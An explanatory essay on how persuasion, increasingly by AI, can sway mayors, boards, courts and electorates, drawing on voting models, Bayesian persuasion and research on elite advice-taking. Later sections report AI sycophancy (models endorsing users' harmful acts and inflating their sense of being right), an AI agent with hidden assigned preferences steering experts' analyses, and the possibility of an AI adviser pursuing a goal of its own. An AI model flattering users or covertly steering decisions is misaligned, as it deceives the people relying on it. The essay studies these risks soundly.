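In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging approvals. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower level and then a higher level both approve it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one evaluator accepts it. If each of two evaluators independently approves a bad project with probability q, the project gets through the hierarchy with probability q² and through the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − q)². At q = 0.30, these are 9% and 51%. In the city, the hierarchy might be a contracts office that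 screens everything before the mayor sees it, and the polyarchy might be two department heads who can each sign alone.

Sah and Stiglitz describe the hierarchy as centralized and the polyarchy as decentralized. These labels can mislead when the concern is whether one person can decide alone, because anyone in the polyarchy can approve a project alone and nobody in the hierarchy can. A company that lets every regional manager sign contracts has decentralized its decisions, but it has also given a persuader many separate chances to find one manager who is easily persuaded.

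Requiring more approvals also stops some good projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size that require any number of approvals. They found that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and the average project would break even. A committee should require more than a simple majority when members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one and the average project would lose money.

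Persuaders with bad contracts make members more likely to approve them and bring more of them to a vote. Suppose each of five members approves a good contract with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Suppose also that good and bad contracts are equally common, and that a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good. The best rule is then to require three approvals. If AI persuasion raises the 0.3 to 0.6, the best rule is to require four. Moving from three to four then cuts the share of bad contracts that pass from 68% to 34%, but it also cuts the share of good ones from 94% to 74%. If a bad contract did three times as much harm as a good one did good, the best rule would be to require all five approvals, which would block two-thirds of the good contracts.

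Very strict rules also favour existing practice over time, because a body that needs unanimous approval seldom acts on a new option. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes this in a review of this research.

### Causing a decision and blocking one

A persuader may also want a body to do nothing. Suppose all five board members would vote to cancel the parking contract after it has begun to lose money, and the company wants to stop them. If the vote must be unanimous, the company needs to change only one member's mind.

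| Approvals required, out of five | Persuader causes a bad approval (q = 0.30) | Persuader blocks a good approval (q = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 47% | 3% |
| 3 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% |

For the mayor, both figures are 30%. Of the voting rules, only a simple majority protects equally well against both aims, and any change that makes one aim harder to achieve makes the other easier. Whether a strict rule makes a body harder to sway therefore depends on the aim. Under a unanimity rule, the same board would be nearly impossible to talk into the parking contract but, once it had signed, very easy to talk out of cancelling it.

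The parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth is an extreme example. From the mid-17th to the late 18th century, any single member could end a session and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers that wanted to keep the state weak needed only one willing member, and they often used bribes to get one. Bribery is not persuasion in the sense used here, but persuasion would also have had to win over only one member. Many historians regard the rule as a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline.

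The danger of blocking depends on what happens if the body does nothing. If the city's existing parking system works well, blocking a proposal does little harm, and a strict rule is a sensible defence. But if a harmful contract is already in force or an emergency is under way, the persuader may want delay, and a lone decider is safer than a body that needs everyone's consent.

### Which assumptions are least realistic

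The formula depends on assumptions that do not hold for real decision-making bodies. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Condorcet's theorem: voters are equally competent, more often right than wrong, and independent of each other, and each picks exactly one of two options. The calculations above use all of these except the assumption that voters are more often right than wrong. They also assume that members do not discuss the matter and that the persuader treats them all alike.

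Members are rarely equally easy to persuade. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Adding weaker members can therefore make a group's decisions worse, even when its average member is sound. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a 2003 result by Karotkin and Paroush that majority votes can become less accurate as a group grows if the newcomers are much less competent. For instance, a board of three experienced members, each with a q of 0.2, would approve a bad contract by majority vote 10% of the time. Adding two inexperienced members, each with a q of 0.6, would raise that to 23%.

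When committee members differ in how sure they need to be before approving a policy, letting one of them decide alone can be the best arrangement. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models a lobbyist who wants a policy enacted whether it is good or bad, and a committee whose members all want only good policies to pass. The lobbyist designs a test and publishes its results, and the members can then pay to investigate privately before they vote. Akkar proves that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. She would investigate if the evidence left her unsure, so the lobbyist provides enough to satisfy her. Good policies then always pass, bad ones pass no more often than under any other rule, and no member has to pay for an investigation.

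For example, suppose a policy has an even chance of being good. If the decider approves once she is 60% sure, the lobbyist can design a test that passes all good policies and two-thirds of bad ones. If she insists on being 90% sure, the test can pass at most one in nine bad ones.

Akkar's result depends on a lobbyist who cannot falsify his test results and on members who interpret them correctly, which excludes much of what makes AI persuasion worrying. It also depends on giving the decision to the most demanding person, and cities do not choose mayors that way. Still, it is a fair objection to judging a structure only by its number of members. Akkar also cites models in which members cannot investigate for themselves. In those models, the best voting rule is often unanimity, because the lobbyist must then satisfy the member who is hardest to convince.

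Independence between members is the least realistic assumption. Even with a secret ballot, members may have read the same report or heard the same witness. If either all five members gave in or all five resisted, the board would approve the contract 30% of the time at q = 0.30, the same as the mayor. Discussion could raise or lower that figure, since a colleague may repeat a false claim or notice that it is false.

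Assuming that the persuader cannot choose whom to talk to is almost as unrealistic. A company that talks to each of the five members three times, for fifteen conversations in all, succeeds 78% of the time. But if it can tell who has already agreed, it will use the remaining conversations on the others. It then needs only three successes in fifteen attempts, and its chance rises to 87%, even if it tells every member the same thing.

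## What does a persuader gain by telling different members different things?

The company could also make a different case to each board member. It might show one member a study of traffic delays and another a revenue forecast, and let both assume that their colleagues had seen much the same. The voting formula cannot show what this is worth, because it treats each member's chance of giving in as a fixed number. Economists approach the question through Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the persuader chooses what evidence to produce, and the listener knows this and reasons correctly about whatever she sees. ("Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.)

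### A prosecutor and one judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates its model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

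In 100 such cases where 30 defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the incriminating reports then concern guilty people, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. If the investigation incriminated a 31st innocent person, an incriminated defendant would more likely be innocent than guilty, and she would acquit everyone.

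The judge loses nothing by listening to the prosecutor. If she ignored him and always acquitted, she would be right in 70 cases. If she followed his reports, she would also be right in 70, correctly convicting 30 people and acquitting 40.

### A prosecutor and several judges

Now suppose three judges hear the case and a conviction requires two votes. If they all see the same report, the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions. But he could order different tests for each judge, so that each sees only her own results and bases her vote on them alone. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a similar setting, in which a sender who knows the truth commits in advance to a rule for sending private messages, and each receiver then acts on her own.

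When the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor sends all three judges incriminating reports. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor needs to mislead only two judges, and he can pick a different pair each time. Over 100 cases, each judge will follow her incriminating reports as long as no more than 30 of them concern innocent people, so the prosecutor can send the three judges 90 misleading reports in total. Each wrongful conviction takes two, so he can get 45 of them, 15 with each possible pair. With the 30 guilty defendants, that makes 75 convictions.

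With n judges and k votes needed, he has 30n misleading reports and uses k for each wrongful conviction. The conviction rate is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 × n/k, capped at 1. If a very large panel decides by majority, k is just over half of n, so n/k approaches 2 and the rate approaches 90%. Under unanimity, n/k is 1 and the rate stays at 60%, because he has to mislead every judge to convict an innocent person.

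| Judges | Votes needed | Convictions with one report for all | Convictions with separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 60% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Very large panel | Just over half | 60% | Nearly 90% |

Each of the three judges still votes correctly in 70 cases out of 100, but the panel reaches the right verdict in only 55. If the judges' errors were independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, the majority would be right in 78. The prosecutor makes the panel less accurate than a single judge by controlling which judges err in the same cases.

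Suppose the parking contract has a 0.3 chance of being good for the city, and everyone approves it once they believe that chance is at least 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the company wins over the mayor 60% of the time, a five-member board 80% of the time and a referendum nearly 90% of the time. In the voting formula, a weak persuader did worse against a board than against a mayor, but here the mayor is never the easier target.

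The prosecutor can win slightly more convictions when the judges differ in strictness. Chan, Li and Wang (2015) explain why in *Discriminatory Persuasion*. A public report strong enough to convince the judge whose vote completes the majority is stronger than the more lenient judges need, and private reports let the persuader use that surplus to win over stricter ones. Suppose the three judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The prosecutor can then mislead them in 45, 30 and 20 cases respectively, a total of 95. Each wrongful conviction takes two votes, so there are 47.5 on average, and the conviction rate is 77.5%. Under unanimity only the strictest judge matters, and the rate falls to 50%.

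### When members compare notes

The scheme fails if the judges share all their reports before voting. A guilty defendant never produces an exonerating report, so a single such report proves innocence. In each of the 45 wrongful convictions, one judge has such a report, so a panel that shared everything would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. A prosecutor who expects the judges to share will go back to one report for everybody and get 60 convictions. He cannot do better, because reports that everyone shares amount to one public report.

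A persuader gains nothing by telling members different things once a group large enough to block the decision shares everything it has heard. If two of three judges always confer, they vote the same way and decide every case, so the prosecutor again gets at most 60%. On a panel of five that needs three votes, a prosecutor who knows that one pair confers can tell both the same thing and still get 80%. With two such pairs he gets 75%, and with three judges who all share he gets 60%. If conviction takes four votes, a single pair removes his gain, because those two can block a conviction.

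This condition is much easier to meet on a board than in an electorate. Three board members can compare over lunch what the company told them. Voters talk mainly to family and friends, and groups of that size are far too small to block a referendum. The company could therefore tell each household a different story and still get close to 90%. A journalist who collected and published the messages would do more to stop this strategy than thousands of private conversations.

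The persuader can also design messages that still work after some have leaked. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) measures how much the persuader loses by doing so. If the persuader values each additional agreement more than the one before, the worst-case loss grows with the number of leaked messages each person may see, and it can reach a factor roughly proportional to the number of people.

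### When members ask whether their vote matters

So far each judge has voted on her own report as if she were deciding alone. A more calculating judge would consider when her vote changes the verdict. On the panel of three, it does so only if exactly one colleague votes to convict. When the defendant is guilty, all three judges have incriminating reports, so no single vote changes the verdict. Her vote is decisive only when the prosecutor has misled her and one colleague, which happens only if the defendant is innocent. If she cares only about the verdict, she should acquit regardless of her report.

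*Persuading Strategic Voters* finds the same problem in general. Private messages help a persuader whose listeners vote on their own beliefs, but voting that way is then not in any listener's interest. If the proposal does not need unanimous agreement, the persuader can avoid this problem by ensuring that no single vote is ever decisive. In the court example, he would mislead one more judge than he needs for a conviction. This removes his whole gain from private messages on a panel of three and cuts the conviction rate on a panel of five from 80% to 67.5%. On a very large panel, misleading one extra judge barely lowers the conviction rate.

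Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, show that a persuader can do far better still against members who reason this way. Under any rule short of unanimity, he can get approval almost every time. On the panel of three, he could send everyone an incriminating report in about 99% of cases, guilty or innocent, and make the reports informative only in the rest:

| Judges with incriminating reports | When the defendant is guilty | When the defendant is innocent |
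|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Exactly two | 1% | 0.1% |
| Exactly one | 0.1% | 1% |

A judge with an incriminating report knows that her vote matters only if exactly one colleague also has one. In those cases the defendant is guilty 81% of the time (0.3 × 1% against 0.7 × 0.1%), so she votes to convict. By the same reasoning, a judge with an exonerating report puts the chance of guilt at 4% when her vote matters, so she votes to acquit. Every judge therefore follows her own report, and the panel convicts more than 99% of the time.

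A real board would probably not be this calculating. A member who simply asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty would say about 30% and acquit. The result also assumes that members care only about the outcome, not about having voted for something bad. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) assume instead that voting for the proposal harms a member personally, as it might harm a councillor with angry constituents. Private messages still help the persuader, and the members who would be harmed least are the most likely to vote for the proposal when it is the wrong choice. But an earlier version of the paper (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) adds that the persuader cannot guarantee approval if no member would support the proposal when deciding alone and without persuasion.

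Bardhi and Guo find that it makes no difference whether the messages are private or public when approval must be unanimous. Each member's vote matters only if everyone else approves, so each already votes as if all the others had received a favourable message. Under other voting rules, they find that members are protected if each judges a different aspect of the project and sees evidence that depends only on that aspect. The persuader then cannot guarantee approval, and every member is better off than if the persuader could base each message on all the aspects together.

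Bardhi and Guo give less reason for optimism about talk among members than the simple court example does. If members announce their messages to each other before voting, it is stable for them to tell the truth and pool what they know, provided they would then agree on what to do. But it is also stable for them to announce nothing useful and vote as the persuader intended. Theory alone cannot settle which a real board would do.

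### When members want different things

Comparing notes does not protect members when the persuader exploits a conflict of interest between them, because he can do that with a public message. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and majority rule, which fits a council whose three members each represent a district. A contract is worth +1.1 to one district and −1 to each of the other two, but nobody knows which district would gain. Without more information, each member expects a loss of 0.3, so all three vote no. If they knew which district would gain, two would still vote no.

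The company now commissions a study that truthfully names one district that will lose, and shares the full result with all three members. The members for the other two districts each see an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an expected gain of 0.05, so they vote yes. The contract passes whichever district it helps, even though each member expected to lose from it before the study.

A mayor who cared about the whole city would reject the contract, because the districts would lose 0.9 in total. A unanimity rule would also block it, because the member for the named district would refuse. Alonso and Câmara show more generally that under a simple majority, at least half of the voters are no better off with the politician's information than with none. Under unanimity, no voter is worse off with the information. If voters rank proposals the same way and would all make the same choice once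 they knew the truth, each does at least as well under unanimity as under any other rule, because unanimity forces the politician to provide better evidence. Unanimity remains weak against a persuader who wants to block a decision.

### Persuading a key member first

A persuader can also speak to only one member and let her convince the rest. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade in *Consensus Building* (2007). In their model, each member may gain or lose from a project, and its sponsor controls who gets a full report on it. Reading the report takes time and effort, so a member may approve or reject the project without reading it.

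Suppose a contract is worth +1 to a member if it suits her and −1 if it does not, and reading the report lowers her payoff by 0.2. If she thinks the chance that the contract suits her is below 20%, she will not read the report. Above 80% she won't read it either, because she already expects to approve. If nobody offers her the report, she approves when the chance is at least 50%.

Now suppose two members must both agree. The treasurer sees a 30% chance that the contract suits her, and the chair sees an 18% chance that it suits him. Both know that any contract that suits the chair also suits the treasurer. The chair on his own would refuse to open the report, so the company gives it to the treasurer. She finds that the contract suits her 30% of the time, and says so when it does. The chair's estimate then rises to 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%, and he approves without reading the report. The contract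 passes 30% of the time, but it would never pass if the chair decided alone. The chair loses on two out of five of the contracts that pass.

A second required approval can therefore make a proposal easier to pass. Suppose half of the potential committee members will read a report and approve it 40% of the time, while the other half will approve only if a colleague who has read it does. A single person picked at random approves 20% of the time, but a random pair approves 30%, because a pair is more likely to include a reader.

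A less keen member is often more useful to the persuader than the keenest one. If the treasurer had started out 90% sure, she would have approved without reading, and the chair would have learned nothing from her support. Alonso and Câmara similarly conclude that a politician's ideal endorser is less biased towards the proposal than the politician, but more biased than the voters.

Members who talk to each other do not necessarily stop a cascade. In the basic model of *Consensus Building*, the sponsor can do just as well without controlling what members tell each other, because he wants the treasurer's opinion to reach the chair. But Caillaud and Tirole call this result fragile. For instance, it could fail if the treasurer were unsure after reading the report, because she might then ask the chair to check it too.

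### What AI changes

With cheap AI conversations, the company could tell different things to each of 60,000 voters, just as it could with five board members, and keep track of what each person has heard. Working out what to tell each person was never the main obstacle. According to *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020), a computer can quickly find a scheme for messaging voters privately in this kind of vote, whereas the best public message can be hard even to approximate.

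AI also makes it easier to study each member. This matters little with the panel of identical judges, because the prosecutor doesn't need to know anything about each one. It is more useful for starting a cascade, where the company has to find out who is undecided and whose opinion the others trust. An AI system could search years of minutes and voting records for this information, although no experiment appears to have tested how well it would do.

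The small benefit of personalization in experiments is weak evidence on either question, because those experiments measured only how much a tailored message sways one person. The prosecutor's gain comes from coordinating messages across several people, and it would exist even if every message had the same effect on everyone. A persuader also may not need to know individual voters to sway a large election. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) shows that, in theory, he can almost surely do so without tailoring his messages to them.

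The persuader gains less when some members pay no attention. All of these models except Caillaud and Tirole's assume that everyone takes in what the persuader sends. Suppose two of five board members ignore the company's material and vote no. The company must then convince all three of the others, and its success rate falls from 80% to 60%. In a referendum where everyone starts out opposed and only 1% of voters pay attention, a persuader would have no chance of winning. The calculation for large groups is therefore a poor forecast for an electorate, and a better guide to a large body whose members have to read the material, such as a legislature.

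The models also leave out lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that being free to lie gains a persuader nothing against one careful listener, because she discounts what he tells her. Lying helps him when listeners believe too much. If judges took every incriminating report as proof, the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted by incriminating them all, whether he faced one judge or a hundred. His only reason to tell judges different things would be to avoid getting caught. The best-informed judge might spot a false claim made to the whole panel, but he could keep a private one from her.

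## Are leaders harder to persuade than ordinary citizens?

The calculations so far assumed that a mayor, a board member and a voter are equally likely to give in, which may be wrong. When each member of the five-member board had a 30% chance of giving in, the company won over the board 16% of the time. A mayor would be safer than the board with a 10% chance of giving in, but far less safe with a 50% chance.

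Officials may be harder to persuade than most voters because they know more about public business, have sat through many sales pitches, and take the blame for mistakes. But they are also busy, confident, and surrounded by people who depend on their goodwill, which may make them easier to persuade. Researchers have tested parts of both explanations, mostly without AI.

### The same experiments on elites and the public

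In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer gathered 26 studies in which researchers ran the same randomized experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The studies included 162 treatments (things the researchers varied, such as the wording of a scenario), and Kertzer compared how much each one changed the two groups' answers. The effects differed significantly for 39 treatments, but about eight of the 162 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the groups responded identically. After he corrected for this, 19 differences remained significant, or 12% of the comparisons.

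At face value, this means that leaders respond much as everyone else does, and that experiments on the public are a fair guide to mayors. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked the finding in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* by removing 23 treatments that did not fit the question, such as placebos, and combining nearly identical tests. Kertzer's finding held, although the share of significant differences rose. They also found that few treatments had clearly changed anyone's answers.

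| Treatments compared | Number | Share where elites and public clearly differed |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 12% |
| After removing misfits and combining similar tests | 90 | 23% |
| Treatments that clearly moved the public | 28 | 43% |
| Treatments that clearly moved the elites | 30 | 63% |

Two groups will seem to respond alike to a treatment that affects neither of them. Many treatments may have failed because participants paid little attention. Others may have had real effects that the studies were too small to detect. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

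The higher percentages in the table are not strong evidence that leaders are different, either. Each comes from about 30 treatments. In a small sample, an effect is more likely to be significant if chance has exaggerated it, and an exaggerated effect in one group will tend to differ from the effect in the other. The percentages also count differences in both directions, so they don't show whether the elites moved more or less than the public. Guntermann and Lenz conclude that the question needs more experiments in which the treatment demonstrably works.

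Few of the 26 studies tried to persuade anyone. One that did, *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), gave opinion pieces to members of the public and to a sample of elites. The pieces changed the views of both groups, but the public's marginally more. Helland, Monkerud and Løyning (2018) had parliamentarians and students play a lobbying game, and the experienced parliamentarians did worse. That may be because politicians are less used to laboratory games, but neither result suggests that a career in politics makes people much harder to persuade.

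Elites and the public also start from similar opinions. Among participants who had received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kertzer had found that the groups' foreign policy views become much more alike after adjusting for demographics. His abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps to "basic compositional differences" between the groups rather than to the elites' expertise. If that holds for city business, a mayor's view of the parking contract may owe more to education and background than to experience with contracts.

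Experience does not seem to remove common errors of judgment. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found them at least as prone to these errors as other people. The politicians were more inclined to keep investing in a failing policy because of money already spent, and to choose whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses.

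A persuader can use all of these tendencies, though attachment to the status quo also protects a city that has not yet changed anything. The company would therefore do better to start with a free six-month trial of its parking system than with a contract. After the trial, the system would be the status quo, and refusing the contract would seem to waste the work already done. The same tendencies would make the mayor slow to cancel a contract that was losing money.

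### Power and advice

Holding power might change how people listen, even if they were ordinary before they gained it. Psychologists use estimation tasks to measure how much people follow advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. Someone who starts at 10, sees 20 and settles on 14 has moved 40% of the way to the adviser's estimate, so the advice had a weight of 40%.

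*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), found that people with more power gave advice less weight, largely because they were more confident in their own judgment. One of its four studies surveyed working professionals, whose coworkers rated how well they took advice. In two others, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others, and in the second of these, the powerful participants' final answers were also less accurate.

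Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found that participants with little or moderate power gave more weight to advice from experts than from novices. Those who felt powerful discounted both equally, partly because they saw the experts as competitors. When the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, these participants gave experts more weight than novices.

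Giving little weight to advice makes a leader harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Suppose a mayor correctly believes that a parking contract would lose the city $1 million a year, and the company claims it would save $3 million. If the mayor gives the company's claim a weight of 50%, the mayor's estimate moves to a saving of $1 million and the mayor signs. At 20%, the estimate is still a loss of $0.2 million and the mayor refuses. Now suppose a friend has already convinced the mayor that the contract would save $1 million, and the finance director correctly says it would lose $3 million. At a weight of 50%, the mayor expects a loss of $1 million and refuses. At 20%, the mayor still expects to save $0.2 million and signs.

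A powerful person may therefore be harder for strangers to persuade and for colleagues to correct. A persuader would want to reach such a person before they form an opinion, or work through someone they don't consider an outsider.

An AI adviser might avoid some of this resistance. If powerful people discount experts partly because they see them as rivals, they may listen more readily to software that isn't competing with them for credit or jobs. This is only a guess, because the experiments on power used human advisers. The participants also either felt powerful for an hour or had authority in ordinary jobs, which is a much less extreme case than a head of government who has been in office for ten years.

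### What reaches the leader

Leaders base their decisions on information that other people bring them, which can go wrong even if everyone works hard and nobody is trying to deceive. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how. A manager wants a worker to investigate a question but cannot observe the worker's effort or check the answer against the truth. The manager can only compare the report with their own impression. The manager therefore has reason to reward agreement, because a careless report would match that impression less often than a careful one. But a worker who has some idea of what the manager thinks will slant the report towards it.

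Suppose the mayor's hunch about a contract is right 70% of the time, and an analyst who investigates is right 80% of the time. The mayor rewards the analyst for reports that match the hunch. An analyst who doesn't know the hunch does best by reporting honestly, which produces a match 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). An analyst who knows the hunch can repeat it and match every time. The mayor then learns nothing from the report and is right 70% of the time, instead of the 80% possible by following an honest report.

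The problem is worse for a ruler whose advisers might overthrow him. In Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model (*Dictators and Their Viziers*, 2011), a competent adviser is more dangerous because he can better judge which plots against the ruler would succeed. Weak and threatened dictators therefore choose mediocre but loyal advisers, which makes them the least likely to get good information even though they need it most.

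Elected leaders and their circles also misjudge the people they govern. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A 2021 study by Steven Rosenzweig, which Guntermann and Lenz single out, found that members of the public expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, whereas elites thought, if anything, that such support might help.

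Errors like these can let a persuader sway a leader without arguing for the merits of a proposal. The company could falsely tell the mayor that voters want to replace the old parking system. A mayor with a poor sense of what voters think could not easily tell that this was false, and might sign a contract that neither the mayor nor the voters wanted.

### An AI adviser that agrees

An AI system trained to please its users is in much the same position as Prendergast's analyst. Users usually cannot check its answers, so developers who train it on users' ratings reward it partly for agreeing. Users also tend to reveal their hunches in their questions, such as when a mayor asks a chatbot to explain why a contract is good value.

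*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) applies a broader version of this argument to autocracies. A democratic government hears about its failures from voters, journalists and courts, whether it wants to or not. An autocrat who has silenced these sources may hope that AI can replace them by analysing data on the whole population. But frightened citizens censor what they write and frightened officials falsify what they report, so a system that learns from this data produces a picture that suits the ruler. He acts on it, people adjust their behaviour to his orders, and the next round of data seems to prove him right.

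This argument is strongest for data on opinions and loyalty. Satellite images of crops and readings from power stations don't depend on what people dare to write, so an autocrat who used AI to analyse them might learn that his officials were lying.

Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, similarly warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". An adviser who agrees with everything eventually becomes known for it, but a leader may take the same agreement from an AI as independent confirmation.

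The best measurements of sycophancy come from ordinary users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than people did across requests for personal advice, descriptions of quarrels and statements about harmful acts. They sided with the person asking in 51% of the 2,000 cases where members of an online forum had judged that person to be wrong. They also endorsed 47% of the statements about harmful acts, which included forging a former supervisor's signature.

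The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI system over eight rounds of chat. For half of them, the system was about as sycophantic as commercial models.

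People who talked with the sycophantic system rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Single replies to imagined quarrels had larger effects, increasing how right people felt by 62% and 43%. Neither warm wording nor telling participants that the reply came from a person changed these effects. But the effects were stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective, which fits Yarhi-Milo's worry about a machine's authority.

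Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the system more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare an adviser who endorses with one who criticizes, and the criticism may account for some of the difference. The researchers tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. The experiments concerned personal quarrels, so they do not measure how much flattery would change a decision about a contract or a war. Still, sycophancy is unlikely to affect only people who are already vulnerable, because the results held after the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

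Even an experienced leader may not be able to correct fully for an AI system's flattery. In the formal model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), an AI system has more information than the person it advises. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who don't realize this mistake the tilt for information. Realizing it lets them correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice has become less responsive to the facts.

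For instance, if a chatbot added $1 million to every estimate of a contract's savings, an alert mayor could subtract it. But if it described every loss as "close to breaking even", the mayor couldn't work out from that description whether the city stood to lose $100,000 or $10 million.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. A mayor with a good finance office would therefore get better answers from the same chatbot than a dictator surrounded by mediocre loyalists, and the dictator's existing information problem would grow. Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters least when people already believe what they would like to be true, and most when their beliefs and wishes diverge. The most exposed leader would be one who wants a war but suspects that his army is not ready, because tilted advice could remove the doubt holding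 him back.

### An adviser with no career to protect

Courtiers flatter because they can lose their jobs or their lives for being honest. A chatbot has no post to lose and no faction to serve, so it could tell a ruler that the army is weak or that his favourite minister is stealing. It could also free him from having to choose between competent and loyal advisers, because even a very capable chatbot has no palace guard to turn against him. One objection to Harari's claim that autocrats are easy prey for AI is that paranoid rulers would never trust it. These advantages may answer that objection, since a ruler who fears everyone around him has more reason than most to prefer a machine.

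AI could also improve the information leaders receive. A Lawfare article argues that presidents will certainly use AI, partly because they would otherwise fall behind company chiefs and even their own subordinates who use it. It suggests that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, AI could have combined the available intelligence better and perhaps predicted Soviet moves. The CIA found the Soviet missile sites before they were ready for use, but vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island.

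The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some support for an honest AI adviser, since they suggest that people will accept some contradiction from a machine. Participants whose AI system criticized them felt less sure they were right than those whose system flattered them. In letters to the other person, 75% of the criticized group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered group. But the criticized participants were also less inclined to use the system again, and a leader who dislikes one AI system can switch to another. Its developer would then lose a customer, and in a dictatorship may also have good reason to fear the leader.

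A ruler who trusts an AI adviser because it seems to have no ambition must still trust whoever trains it, supplies its data and can change its instructions. If the system replaces ten rival courtiers, whoever controls it has more influence than any of them had, and the ruler loses advisers who had reason to expose each other's lies. If the system were pursuing a goal of its own, the ruler would trust it because it appeared to have none.

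The honesty of the answer a leader gets therefore depends heavily on the request. Even a chatbot that tends to agree with its users is more likely to point out the contract's flaws when a mayor asks for the strongest case against it than when the mayor asks for help with the announcement speech.

### Experts, executives and a president

None of the experiments so far have tested whether an AI system can sway serving mayors, ministers or judges on their own official decisions. The nearest evidence comes from trials on professionals.

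For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy has caused. Each specialist analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. The analysis involved four technical choices, such as which method to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists did not know it had been assigned a preference.

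The specialists followed the agent's preference in 86% of the technical choices, when 50% would be expected by chance. Often they switched to it after taking the other side. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but the effect of that preference was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. Its preferences on the technical choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the final recommendations mainly through the technical choices that led to them.

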